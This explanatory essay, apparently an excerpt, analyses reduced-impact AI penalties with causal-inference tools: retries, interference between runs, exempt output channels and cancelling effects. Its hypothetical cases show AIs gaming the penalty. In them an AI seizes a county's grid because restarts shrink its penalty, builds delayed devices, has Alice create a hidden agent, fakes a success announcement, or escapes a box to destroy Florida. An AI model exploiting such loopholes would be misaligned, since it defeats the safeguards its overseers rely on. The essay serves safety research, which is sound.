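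The AI's own forecasts shrink in the same way. The plan to seize the county's electricity had R = 0.880. If the AI expects people to restart it nine times in ten, and expects its replacement to choose the same plan, R falls to 0.088. With μ = 0.05, the AI would have worked from stock under the original penalty. With the smaller R, seizing the electricity has an expected u of 0.9999 and scores 0.9999 − 0.05 × 0.088 = 0.9955. Working from stock scores 0.9900, so the AI seizes the electricity.

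The formula fails if people don't choose at random where to try again. A town that always replaces its AI has the same outcome whichever way the coin falls, so it contributes nothing to the measured effect. Suppose only Town C does this. Its effect was +7, the largest of the six, and the other five add up to −1. The expected result of the trial is then −1/6 of a day, although the true average effect is +1 and the formula with r = 1/6 gives +0.83.

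### Two repairs

Armstrong and Levinstein point to two of Armstrong's forum posts for possible repairs. *humans get different counterfactuals* deals with people's reactions to a very rare failure. They might conclude that all their models are wrong and behave wildly, or they might switch the AI on again. The post adds a second random event in front of X, which blocks one signal in a hundred, and people can't tell which of the two events caused a failure. If X blocks one signal in a million, the chance that X caused any given failure is about one in 10,000, so people treat the failure as an ordinary one. Because they expect a failure in one run in a hundred, they also have reason to decide beforehand what to do about it.

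The extra event makes people less surprised, but r falls only if they commit to not trying again and keep that commitment. The extra event would also help a real trial. If the first event is random too, and people respond to both kinds of failure in the same way, the designers can use its failures as undone branches and no longer have to wait for a one-in-a-million event.

The other post, *Acausal trade barriers*, changes the AI's utility. In its example, two AIs cannot communicate, and one values paperclips while the other values staples. Each can make either one of the items it values or ten of the items the other values. Since they reason identically, each expects the other to choose as it does, and both make ten for the other. To prevent this trade, the post subtracts from each AI's utility the amount expected if that AI had never started. The ten paperclips would exist even without the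 paperclip AI, so the subtraction cancels them, and the AI makes one paperclip of its own.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest adapting this to retries but don't work out how. One way is to subtract from the task utility the value the AI expects it to have if X = 0. If a fraction r of erased AIs have replacements that follow the same plan, the task gain is multiplied by 1 − r, as the penalty is. U is then 1 − r times what it would be without retries, so the AI ranks its plans as if there were no retries. In the example with μ = 0.05, working from stock scores 0.0990 and the seizure scores 0.0956.

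The subtraction works only if the AI treats its replacement's choice as tied to its own. If it treats the replacement's plan as fixed, the same amount is subtracted for every option, so the AI's ranking of its options doesn't change.

### A harmful plan shared by successive AIs

The LessWrong user who doubted that any X is random enough also described a worse consequence of retries. Suppose every AI in a series would destroy the world if it started. Erasing the first only lets the second destroy the world instead, so the first has almost no impact by the proposed measure.

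Let R be the change in the probability of disaster, and suppose that an AI which chooses the harmful plan is certain to succeed. If people replace a fraction r of erased AIs, the first AI's penalty is:

| | Replacement would be harmless | Replacement would cause the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| First AI is harmless | 0 | r |
| First AI causes the disaster | 1 | 1 − r |

If the first AI expects a harmless replacement, the penalty works as intended. If it expects a destructive one and r = 0.9, the penalty is 0.1 for causing the disaster and 0.9 for refraining, because a surviving world differs more from the expected baseline than a ruined one. Destruction gets the smaller penalty whenever r exceeds one half. It doesn't follow that AIs would come to expect each other to be destructive, and a series of harmless AIs is just as stable. But when retries are common, the penalty doesn't favour the harmless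 series over the destructive one.

Another reader suggested waiting before starting a replacement. During the delay, the undone branch lacks the AI, so any early damage counts in full. The objector replied that if a replacement would start after three months, each AI could build a device that goes off in the fourth month. The disaster would then happen at the same time in both branches, and only the traces of building the device would differ. Comparing the branches over a longer period doesn't help, since both contain the disaster, and stopping the comparison at three months leaves it out.

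The objector also considered replacing an erased AI with one that relies on some other safety technique, and pointed out that if the technique fails, the baseline is a ruined world, which the reduced-impact AI would have a reason to imitate. The objector also argued that if the technique works, there was no need for the reduced-impact AI. That doesn't follow, because the alternative might be safe but slow or expensive, and the reduced-impact AI would still be worth having.

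A more direct remedy is to make one switch control the AI and all its possible replacements. If X = 0, a lock keeps every equivalent AI off for the whole period that R covers. Then r = 0, and the AI receives the full penalty for a disaster, whatever it expects of its successors. The lock has to outlast any device an AI could hide, and people have to leave it in place.

### When other runs change the outcome

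So far, each town's outcome has depended only on its own switch. When it also depends on other towns' switches, statisticians call this interference. A town then has no single Y(0), because its outcome without a disciple varies with how many other towns have one.

Take a simple model in which a town's number of bad days is

Y = 10 + aX + bp,

where p is the share of other towns whose output gets through. Tossing a coin for each town measures a, while going from no disciples anywhere to disciples everywhere changes the average by a + b. Two invented cases show how far apart these can be:

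| Case | a | b | Effect found by the trial | Effect of disciples everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories compete for a fixed number of orders | +4 | −4 | +4 | 0 |
| Towns share one river | +1 | +3 | +1 | +4 |

In the first case, disciples win orders from factories without one, so production and pollution only move from town to town. In the second, most of the dirt drifts past other towns, so the undone towns suffer too. In a trial that lets half the outputs through, towns with a disciple have 12.5 bad days and towns without one have 11.5, but towns on a river with no disciples anywhere have only 10.

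Competing AI systems can have the same effect as a retry. If a rival company's AI takes over the customers whenever the switch erases the first AI, and does much the same things for them, r is high even though nobody restarted the first AI.

News is another kind of interference. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that reports and discussion of an AI having done anything at all might influence AI development, economic policy or even philosophy. In that case no value of μ is safe, because the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact. *The mathematics of reduced impact* treats this mainly as a problem for the first runs, since one more run makes little difference once such AIs are in general use. Armstrong therefore suggests that designers commit to a million experiments. The publicity would then occur whether or not the switch erased any particular run, so it would not count towards that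 run's R.

That makes the penalty usable for a single AI but leaves the total impact as large as before. In the river example with a million towns, one disciple adds one bad day in its own town and three millionths of a bad day in each of the others. Nobody could detect the effect on the other towns in a trial, but with a million disciples these small effects add up to three bad days in every town.

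Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. This can happen even if each has a penalty of zero. Suppose a power grid fails if more than 1,000 disciples draw on it, and 2,000 are running. Erasing any one makes no difference to the blackout, so each correctly computes R = 0.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, using a method they cite from *Utility vs Probability*. The method rescales an AI's utility so that the AI acts as if an event had different odds, without giving it false beliefs. An AI that acts as if the others were off has no reason to contribute one part of a harmful plan and rely on them for the rest. But it would still draw power from the grid, because one disciple on its own is harmless. A single switch for all 2,000 disciples would reveal the blackout.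 Armstrong and Levinstein call indifference a patch for one particular problem and would prefer a proof that no other problems remain.

### Randomising groups of towns

Statisticians apply this idea by randomising whole clusters. Designers could divide the country into river basins and toss one coin per basin, so that either all the towns in a basin have disciples or none do. If basins don't affect one another, the difference between the two groups is a + b, the full +4 in the river example.

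Randomizing by basin requires a larger trial, because towns in the same basin share weather and industry, so the information they provide partly overlaps. With m towns in each basin and a correlation of c between their outcomes, the number of towns needed rises by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)c. For 100 towns per basin and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is about 6, so the trial that needed 3,100 towns with a fair coin would need roughly 18,000.

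Cluster randomisation doesn't show how much of the effect comes from a town's own disciple and how much from its neighbours'. Two-stage randomisation does. The designers first choose at random what share of outputs each basin will let through, and then toss coins for the towns at that rate. In the river example, they would find:

| Share let through in the basin | Bad days, output erased | Bad days, output let through | Difference |
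|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.6 | 11.6 | +1 |
| 80% | 12.4 | 13.4 | +1 |

Comparing values across a row gives the effect of a town's own disciple. Comparing values down the column of erased outputs gives the spillover, which is 1.8 days for a rise of 60 percentage points. To estimate the spillover from 0 to 100 per cent, designers must either assume that it grows linearly or include some basins at 0 per cent and some at 100 per cent. Assuming linear growth can be dangerous. In the power grid example, a trial that never reached 1,000 disciples would find no sign of a blackout.

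Neither design can measure an effect that reaches every cluster equally. If disciples lower the world price of paperclips or prompt a new national law, the basins without disciples change as much as the others, so subtracting one group's results from the other's cancels the effect. Larger clusters would capture more of these effects, but there are few countries to randomise, and they trade with one another. The first successful deployment happens only once, so no trial can compare many worlds where people heard about it with many where they didn't. An AI could still forecast such effects by supposing that one switch had erased the whole programme, but the designers would have no undone branch to check the forecast against.

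## Can the intended effect be exempted without spoiling the comparison?

Some tasks are worth doing only because they change the world. In one of Armstrong's examples, a comet is heading for Earth. Governments have built a laser on the Moon that could vaporise it, but they lack the data to aim precisely. An AI could supply the coordinates and save the Earth, which would probably be destroyed if the switch erased the AI's output. Any R that covers the fate of the Earth will therefore be enormous for the plan the designers want, so the AI may do nothing.

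The designers want to exempt the destruction of the comet and penalise everything else. Armstrong's first method compares only branches in which the laser received the same message. That spoils the comparison, because a message from the AI carries information about the comet that the same message produced by chance does not. The designers can avoid this error by setting the message themselves. But some exemptions would require one variable to take two different values in the same run, and no experiment can show what would happen then.

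### The output channel

In *Reduced impact AI*, the AI may affect the future through a single wire, the output channel. Call the message on it O. If the AI never starts, a noisy gas connected to the wire types a message at random. Armstrong and Levinstein write the penalty as

R = max over v of |P(V = v | X = 1, O) − P(V = v | X = 0, O)|.

V stands for a long list of variables describing the world, such as the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference between the branches in the probability of any one combination of their values. Because O appears on both sides, the formula compares a world in which the AI sent the message with one in which the gas happened to produce the same message. The laser fires at the same point in both, so R should reflect only the AI's other effects. An AI that sent the coordinates and also seized the electricity grid should still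 have a large R.

The message remains dangerous, and Armstrong calls the channel the only unsafe part of the system. One reader suggested that the AI could aim the laser to shrink the comet and steer the rest into a city. Another wanted to limit the message to the bits that the laser needs, which would leave no room for hidden instructions. Armstrong also considered reducing the penalty for effects through the channel instead of removing it.

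Another difficulty is that noise almost never produces a sensible message. The chance that random bits form a particular 100-byte message is about one in 10²⁴¹. Daniel Dewey pointed out to Armstrong that anyone who saw such a message and knew that X = 0 would conclude that something else, perhaps a cosmic ray, had turned the AI on. Armstrong therefore specified that the gas must have produced the message in the undone branch. A reader thought this might not be enough, because at such odds the AI might judge it more likely that aliens controlled the gas or that it was in a simulation, and might then stop avoiding damage to the real world. The reader proposed asking for one bit at a time.

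### Ten positions for a comet

Even a short and perfectly believable message causes trouble. Suppose that the comet is in one of ten equally likely positions and that the AI knows which. If X = 1, it sends the right number. If X = 0, the gas types one of the ten numbers at random. Let V record only whether the laser hits, and suppose that the message is 7:

- If the AI wrote the message, the comet is at position 7, so the laser hits with probability 1.
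- If the gas wrote it, the comet is at position 7 with probability 0.1, so the laser hits with probability 0.1.

R is therefore 0.9, although the AI has done nothing except send the coordinates. The exemption doesn't lower R, which would also be 0.9 without it, because the laser hits with probability 1 if the AI runs and 0.1 if it doesn't. With n positions, R is 1 − 1/n, so it approaches 1 as the task gets harder.

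The switch makes X independent of the comet's position over all runs, but not over the runs in which the message is 7. In those runs, the comet is always at position 7 if the AI was on, but could be anywhere if it was off. X influences the message, so selecting runs by their message makes the on and off runs no longer exchangeable, as dropping the towns with closed factories did.

The gap vanishes if whoever estimates the probabilities already knows the position:

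| What the estimator knows | P(hit), AI wrote "7" | P(hit), gas typed "7" | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the message | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The message, and that the comet is at position 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

*Reduced impact AI* allows for this repair. Its formula includes background knowledge B, and the paper assigns the calculation to an idealised version of the AI's probability module with almost unlimited time and memory. If that module could calculate the comet's position from B, R would be 0. The real AI would have to estimate the idealised module's result.

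In a trial with many practice targets, the designers could wait until they knew where each target had been, then compare runs with the same message and the same true position. They would also have to match runs on everything else that influences both the message and V. For example, if the AI also chooses when to fire and avoids solar storms, the message carries information about storms, which can cause blackouts whether or not the AI is running.

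### Conditioning on an announcement

Armstrong and Levinstein have a second version for cases where people can recognise success afterwards. Suppose people want stock market advice. If the AI is off, something else in the box gives the advice, such as a person, a chatbot or a random selector, so a coherent message is no longer surprising. If their fortune has grown tenfold after a year, they make an announcement, A, that the advice was good. The penalty now compares the two branches given A instead of O, so a world in which the AI's advice made people rich must resemble one in which they got rich by luck.

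A should not be too rare in the undone branch. In one setup, the adviser recommends one of a thousand stocks, and A is the announcement that this stock outperformed all the others. A random choice would lead to A one time in a thousand, which is unusual but not bizarre. The designers condition on the announcement because it is easier to define than wealth. Telling the AI to bring about A would be very dangerous, since it might fake the announcement. Conditioning on A is safer because people would still be poor after a faked announcement, unlike in worlds where they picked the winning stock by luck, and a good list of variables would capture the difference.

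This version gives the right answer for the ten positions. Let A be the announcement that the laser hit. The AI always succeeds, and the gas succeeds one time in ten wherever the comet is. Given a success, the comet is equally likely to be in any of the ten positions in both branches, so R = 0.

It fails if the AI's success depends on circumstances that matter elsewhere. Suppose that clouds cover the telescopes on half of all nights, and that the AI then has to guess. It succeeds always on clear nights and one time in ten on cloudy ones. The gas succeeds one time in ten in any weather, because the laser is on the Moon. Given A, the probability that the night was clear is

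0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.91

with the AI and 0.50 without it. If V includes the weather, R is 0.41 for clouds that the AI did not move.

The condition also removes the penalty for what happens when the task fails. An AI that would cause a blackout after bad advice has the same R as one that would do no harm, if both behave the same after good advice. A trial would also need many more runs under this condition. If only one undone run in a thousand ends in A, the earlier example would need about 800,000 undone runs instead of nearly 800.

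### Effects through the message and effects around it

Statisticians call the message a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. The designers want to exempt the indirect effect, which passes through the mediator, and penalise the direct effect, which occurs by all other routes.

Let O(1) be the message that the laser would receive with the AI and O(0) the one it would receive without it. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines the two effects with nested potential outcomes. Here Y(1, O(0)) is the outcome if the AI runs but the laser receives the message it would have received without the AI. Then

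direct effect = E[Y(1, O(0)) − Y(0, O(0))],

indirect effect = E[Y(1, O(1)) − Y(1, O(0))],

and the two add up to the average effect of the AI. If Y is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, the direct effect in the comet example is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 and the indirect effect is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The whole effect goes through the channel that the designers meant to exempt. The formula that conditions on O wrongly counts all of it as hidden influence.

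Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls these effects natural and contrasts them with the controlled direct effect, for which the experimenter fixes the mediator. For a chosen message o, the controlled direct effect is E[Y(1, o) − Y(0, o)], and researchers can estimate it by randomising both X and the mediator. For the laser, a second random device would replace the message in some runs, whether or not the AI was on. A randomly drawn 7 hits the comet with probability 0.1 in both branches, which removes the spurious penalty.

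However, an AI can cause harm that depends on its own message. Suppose it builds a device that will black out the county if the laser hits the comet. With random messages, the laser hits one time in ten, so the controlled effect on blackouts, averaged over the messages, is 0.1. With the AI's own message, the blackout is certain. To measure this harm in full, the designers must give the laser the AI's message in both branches and compare Y(1, O(1)) with Y(0, O(1)), which gives an effect of 1.

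In the second of these outcomes, the AI is off, but the laser receives the message that the AI would have written if it had been on. These two conditions can't occur together. Pearl illustrates the problem with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may alter the drug's effect on the disease. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if it caused no headaches. To find out, the manufacturer would have to give each treated patient the amount of aspirin that he would have taken without the drug, but nobody can observe that amount for a treated patient. Randomising X alone therefore doesn't identify the natural effects without further assumptions.

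One such assumption is that, among cases with the same recorded characteristics, the outcome under one treatment is independent of the mediator under the other. According to *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016), researchers can drop it if they replace each case's own mediator value with a random draw from similar cases. For the laser, the draw would come from the AI's past messages. It is the right message if the records include the comet's position. Otherwise it is right only one time in ten, and the designers again measure only a tenth of the harm from the blackout device.

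The other option is to make the mixed case happen. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) argues that a natural direct effect is empirically meaningful only if it is clear how somebody could carry out the intervention. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory of mediation whose claims future randomised trials could test. Doctors usually cannot create the mixed case, but AI designers can let the AI finish its message in a sealed box, then toss one coin for the message and another for all its other actions. If the message gets through and everything else is blocked, the laser receives O(1) in a world where the AI has done nothing else. Comparing these runs with runs in which everything gets through measures the full average harm of the blackout device. But the AI has to write its message before it acts elsewhere, and the box has to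 hold, whereas Armstrong had hoped to manage without serious confinement.

### When both routes share a cause

Suppose the AI cannot find the comet from inside a box and has to take over a network of telescopes. The takeover improves the message, which is exempt, but also deprives airports of weather data, which is not. For a clean comparison, the undone branch would have to include the message that came from the takeover but not the takeover itself.

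Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) prove in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* that, if there are no hidden common causes, an effect along chosen causal paths is unidentified exactly when X influences some variable that leads to the outcome both by a chosen path and by one that was not chosen. The telescopes are such a variable. In these cases, even the results of every possible experiment on the variables would not identify the effect.

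In the paper's example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. Pneumonia and antibiotics both affect survival. Researchers cannot determine how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics as though they had never received AZT, because they would have to treat the pneumonia as present when it affects survival directly and absent when it affects antibiotic use. They can answer the same question about painkillers, since in this model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers patients take for them.

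Suppose one of two observatories tracks the comet, and each does so half the time, with or without the AI. The laser's settings and the message both use the tracking observatory's coordinate system, and the laser misses only if the two systems differ. Designers want the AI's effect through the settings alone, so they need the settings from the branch with the AI and the message from the branch without it. If the AI never changes which observatory tracks the comet, the systems agree and the effect is 0, but if it always does, they differ and the laser always misses. Experiments can't distinguish these two cases, because each observatory does half the tracking in each branch, and setting the observatory or the message by hand doesn't reveal what the AI changed.

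Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use path-specific effects to change what an agent is rewarded for. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it, as with a person's political beliefs. Their objective calculates reward with the delicate part as it would be if the agent had taken a default action, so the agent earns no reward by changing that part.

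In one test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path, because it calculates its score as though the person would stay on the short path even if pushed. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short path.

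Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments cannot identify these effects beyond a single time step, and they compute the effects in simulation under further assumptions. An inaccurate estimate still removes the incentive to manipulate, as long as the assumed delicate state doesn't depend on the agent's action. Errors matter more for an impact penalty, since an AI that underestimates R may go ahead with a harmful plan.

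Removing an incentive also leaves side effects unpenalised. In a simulated recommendation system, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy. It didn't stop the drift, because the simulated users came to like whatever they were shown, and even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat.

Sometimes the effect comes about through other people's decisions. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) consider an AI that recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician who can override it. A different recommendation might have saved the patient because it was a better treatment, or because it would have led the clinician to act differently. To isolate the clinician's part, they keep the AI's original actions but let the clinician act as she would have after the other recommendation. This definition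 combines three courses of events, and the effect cannot be identified, even from experimental data, if the outcome comes more than one step after the action.

To identify it, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the possible values of each variable have a known order, and that a larger random disturbance never moves a variable down that order. In their sepsis simulation, they examined alternative recommendations that would very probably have turned a failure into a success. Even with a fairly trusting clinician, close to 40 per cent of these had most of their effect through the clinician's responses. In a separate simulation, assuming the wrong order sometimes led to large errors.

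The message about the comet would affect people too, since news of the AI's success might lead governments to fund more AIs. Designers who wanted to exempt the laser's response but penalise the governments' response would have to separate two effects of the same message.

### Two AIs and one laser

Armstrong's post *high impact from low impact* avoids an exempt channel by dividing the task between two AIs, which Armstrong and Levinstein call Alice and Bob. Alice supplies the x-coordinate for a laser aimed at an asteroid, and Bob supplies the y-coordinate. Each computes its penalty on the assumption that the other is off. Under that assumption, the laser would miss without a correct y-coordinate, so Alice can send the correct x-coordinate with little impact. Bob reasons the same way about the y-coordinate, and the laser hits the asteroid because both coordinates are correct.

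Suppose that each coordinate has ten equally likely values, and that noise supplies the coordinate of any AI that is off:

| | Bob off | Bob on |
|---|---|---|
| Alice off | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Alice on | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Alice and Bob each receive a penalty of 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 for the hit, although together they raise its probability by 0.99. With a thousand values for each coordinate, each penalty would be about 0.001. The same structure hid the blackout in the power grid example, but here the designers use it to allow a benefit.

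A reader noticed that the assumption also hides some harms. If Bob is off, the asteroid will probably strike, so Alice has little reason to avoid damage that would appear only after the strike. She could run a Ponzi scheme to buy computers, choosing investors who wouldn't want their money back before the asteroid hit. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), objected to the task itself. She argued that a safe mathematical program could find the coordinates given a formal model of the laser and the asteroid, but that without such a model, an AI told to produce the "correct x coordinate" might do so by affecting the world in some unintended way.

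Armstrong's own criticism is that Alice could build another agent that behaves well if Bob is off and wildly if he is on. Her penalty covers only the case where Bob is off, but he is almost always on. The design also breaks down if Alice and Bob are robots that can see each other. Each then has to act as though the other were off while watching it work, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behaviour to become undefined.

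In *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, Armstrong tried to repair this by restricting the concepts that Alice may use in her robot's goals. He allowed "nuclear war" but not "nuclear war if and only if Bob is on". He also required that turning Bob on change the probability of any allowed outcome by no more than a factor of 100. The laser would reduce the risk of a strike by a factor of about ten, so it would pass. A reader replied that a hundredfold increase in the risk of nuclear war would pass too, and Armstrong admitted that this might be "the fatal flaw". He proposed lowering the limit to a factor of two and exempting the asteroid by conditioning on an announcement that it had missed. That brings back the error from the cloudy nights, because whether the asteroid misses depends on the AIs and on anything else that helps or hinders their aim.

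## What does an average effect of zero show, and what can it hide?

If an AI's average effect on an outcome is zero, its output makes that outcome no more or less likely overall. The output may still have changed the outcome in every case, as long as the changes in one direction balance those in the other. Armstrong partly wants such changes to cancel, because almost anything an AI does will alter the weather somewhere, and a penalty that counted every such change would be equally large for harmless and dangerous plans. But averaging can hide serious harm in the same way.

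### Subtracting two forecasts

In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong says the AI should estimate an event's probability with its output let through, then with its output erased, and then subtract, rather than estimate the size of the change directly. His reason is that tiny disturbances in a chaotic system, such as the weather, can grow into large ones. If the AI suspects that its output will make a hurricane strike somewhere else, it knows that the two branches differ greatly, even if it has no idea where the hurricane will go in either.

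Suppose that one hurricane a year strikes one of twenty coastal towns, and that the AI's output is certain to divert it from one town to another. The AI cannot tell which towns. Any given town has a 0.05 chance of a strike in both branches, so subtracting the forecasts gives 0. Estimating the change directly gives 0.10, because there is a 0.05 chance that the hurricane leaves this town and a 0.05 chance that it arrives. If Y is 1 when the hurricane strikes the town and 0 otherwise, the two calculations are

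separate estimation: |E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]| = 0,

direct estimation: E[|Y(1) − Y(0)|] = 0.10.

Separate estimation gives the size of the average effect, while direct estimation gives the average size of the individual effects. A random switch identifies the first but not, in general, the second, which depends on how Y(1) and Y(0) are related within each case. Armstrong called for separate estimation because of chaos, but it also gives the quantity that a trial could check.

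A designer can easily write down the direct version by accident. Naiff and Goel describe each world by a list of numerical features, and one penalty they suggest is the expected value of the largest difference in any feature between the two branches. Suppose one feature is 1 if a hurricane strikes and 0 if not, and a strike has probability 0.5 in each branch. If the AI treats the branches as independent, this feature will differ between them half the time. The penalty is then at least 0.5, even though the two forecasts are identical.

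In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter and serves apricots instead of biscuits. Partly because of the apricots, the voter switches sides, which changes who wins an extremely close election. They argue that this should not count as high impact, since many minor events could have swung such an election. They want to measure the changes that somebody could have predicted beforehand. If the AI gave each candidate an even chance of winning whatever it served, its R for the election is 0, even if historians later trace the result to the apricots. If the AI knew how this voter reacts to apricots, it would have to count the whole election as part of its impact.

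### The sneeze and the hurricane

In the comments on Armstrong's 2012 post, Yudkowsky doubted that anything could have a small impact in a chaotic world. He argued that even transistors switching inside a sealed box have effects that spread and grow, and predicted that an AI penalized for its impact would use nanotechnology to cancel them. Christiano replied that the penalty depends on the AI's current beliefs. Moving a few electrons may have large effects, but the AI will usually give any particular event about the same probability whichever way the electrons moved.

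Yudkowsky answered with a story. Somebody asks an AI whether a computer program ever halts. The AI answers yes, and seeing the answer makes the person sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida itself, in the way that most closely resembles a hurricane.

Christiano objected that a sneeze would not change the probability of a hurricane, which depends on a great many small events. He suggested modelling the hurricane as an exclusive-or of these events, so that it happens exactly when an odd number of them happen. Changing any one event then always changes whether there is a hurricane. But if at least one of the other events is a fair coin toss, the probability of a hurricane is 50 per cent with or without the sneeze.

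The LessWrong user wedrifid replied that this "just isn't true". In the story, a hurricane comes without the sneeze but not with it, and the 50 per cent describes only somebody's ignorance of the other events. The two were using "effect" in different senses. Wedrifid meant the individual effect of this sneeze, which is to prevent one hurricane, while Christiano meant the average effect over everything the AI cannot predict. Armstrong's penalty uses the average, so Christiano was right about R. The AI in the story has a reason to attack Florida only because it somehow knows that the hurricane would have come without the sneeze.

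### How much of the weather would the AI have to predict?

Christiano allowed one exception, an AI with nearly perfect information about nearly all the other events. According to wedrifid, any amount of information would be enough, as long as the AI had some about each of the other events. A short calculation shows how far each claim is right.

Let the hurricane depend on the sneeze and on 100 other independent events, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that the AI gives to those events. Give each event a sign, −1 if it happens and +1 if it doesn't. The mean sign of event i is 1 − 2pᵢ. The product of the 100 signs is −1 exactly when an odd number of the events happen. If q is the probability of an odd number, the mean of the product is therefore 1 − 2q. Because the events are independent, the mean of the product is also the product of the means:

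1 − 2q = (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂) … (1 − 2p₁₀₀).

Without the sneeze, the probability of a hurricane is q. With it, the probability is 1 − q, so the average effect of the sneeze is 1 − 2q, which equals the product of the 100 factors 1 − 2pᵢ. If the AI predicts each event with 90 per cent accuracy, every pᵢ is 0.1 or 0.9 and every factor has size 0.8. The average effect then has size 0.8¹⁰⁰, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, even though the sneeze always changes whether there is a hurricane.

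| Accuracy of the AI's prediction of each event | Size of the sneeze's average effect |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| 90% | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 99% | 0.13 |
| 99.9% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 1 |

So wedrifid was right that the effect is never exactly zero unless one of the events is a fair coin toss to the AI, but it is negligible in practice, as Christiano said, because it shrinks exponentially with the number of events that the AI predicts imperfectly. With a million events instead of 100, even 99.9 per cent accuracy would leave an effect of around 10⁻⁸⁶⁹. Christiano added that Yao's XOR lemma, a result in computer science, supports the same conclusion for events that are fully determined but too hard for the AI to compute.

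The calculation relies on the events being independent. Suppose they come in fifty pairs, and both members of a pair always happen together or not at all. The 100 events then always contribute an even number, so the sneeze alone decides whether there is a hurricane. The AI can foresee the sneeze's effect with certainty, even if it can predict each pair no better than a coin toss.

Later in the thread, wedrifid gave a case that doesn't depend on chaos. Proving that the program halts also proves a theorem, which leads to a new understanding of some applied physics and then to a new technology for producing energy. An AI could foresee this, so answering the question might raise the probability of the technology from, say, 0.1 to 0.7. Yudkowsky welcomed the example because a single predictable effect is enough to give an innocent answer a large penalty. Christiano's version of the design avoids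 this penalty by ending the comparison after an hour and letting people read the answer only afterwards, so R leaves out the physics along with most of the future.

### Better forecasts bring larger penalties

A perfect predictor would find that the sneeze has an effect of 1, provided that all 100 events are predictable in principle. The world is the same as for the AI with 90 per cent accuracy, but the measured impact rises from almost nothing to the maximum because the AI predicts more accurately.

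Armstrong and Levinstein see an advantage in the AI's limits. If it can't predict an event well, its two probabilities for the event are likely to be close, which helps to separate small accidental impacts from large deliberate ones. But this advantage shrinks as the AI improves. Yudkowsky warns in *Low impact* of an impact measure that reaches its maximum for every action, so that the penalty no longer affects which action the AI chooses. A system could pass its tests while its model of the world was crude, then lose its restraint once it learned how much everything affects everything else. Naiff and Goel raise the same concern about changing world models and report finding little research on it.

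The relation between knowledge and penalty holds generally. Let D = Y(1) − Y(0) be the individual effect, and let I be what the AI knows about a case before the switch acts. If its forecasts are correct given what it knows, then

|E[D]| ≤ E[|E[D | I]|] ≤ E[|D|].

The left term is the size of the average effect, which a trial can measure. The middle term is the AI's penalty averaged over many runs, and the right term comes from direct estimation. Both inequalities hold because the size of an average never exceeds the average of the sizes. The penalty equals the left term if the AI knows nothing specific to each case, and the right term if it predicts perfectly.

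A trial's result can also differ from a well-informed AI's estimate when both are correct. Suppose that a perfect predictor's output causes a hurricane in half of its runs and prevents one in the other half. Its penalty is 1 in every run, but the average effect in the trial is 0. The designers could reconcile the two by sorting the runs according to the AI's forecast. The average effect would be +1 in the runs where it expected to cause a hurricane and −1 in those where it expected to prevent one.

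A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* worried that an AI with no penalty for butterfly effects might cause them deliberately. But to aim a butterfly effect, the AI has to expect a particular result, which changes its forecast for X = 1 and raises R. The worry is more serious if the part of the AI that chooses plans can predict more than the part that computes the penalty. The contributor suggested limiting the AI's ability to model the effects of its actions, but acknowledged that this would make it less useful.

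### Gains and losses that cancel

Chaos is not necessary for effects to cancel. Suppose that disciples operate the river gates in 1,000 towns, and that 300 towns flood whether all the outputs go through or the switches erase them all. Two very different situations fit these totals:

| | No town affected | A tenth spared, a tenth flooded |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded in either branch | 300 | 200 |
| Flooded only if the output goes through | 0 | 100 |
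| Flooded only if the switch erases it | 0 | 100 |
| Dry in either branch | 700 | 600 |
| Total flooded with the output | 300 | 300 |
| Total flooded without it | 300 | 300 |

The average effect is 0 in both situations, but in one of them the disciples have flooded 100 towns that would have stayed dry. A larger trial would measure the zero more precisely but wouldn't distinguish the two situations, because both lead to the same flood rate in each branch. The totals limit how many towns could have changed, but they don't determine the number.

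Neyman's null hypothesis is that the average effect is zero, and Fisher's is that every individual effect is zero. Neyman's can be true when Fisher's is false, as with the towns that swapped fates, but if Neyman's is false, Fisher's must be false too. Even so, *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference* (2014) shows that in many realistic experiments the tests reject Neyman's hypothesis and fail to reject Fisher's, even when the effect is the same for every unit. Failing to reject Fisher's hypothesis is therefore weak evidence that the disciples had no effect on any town.

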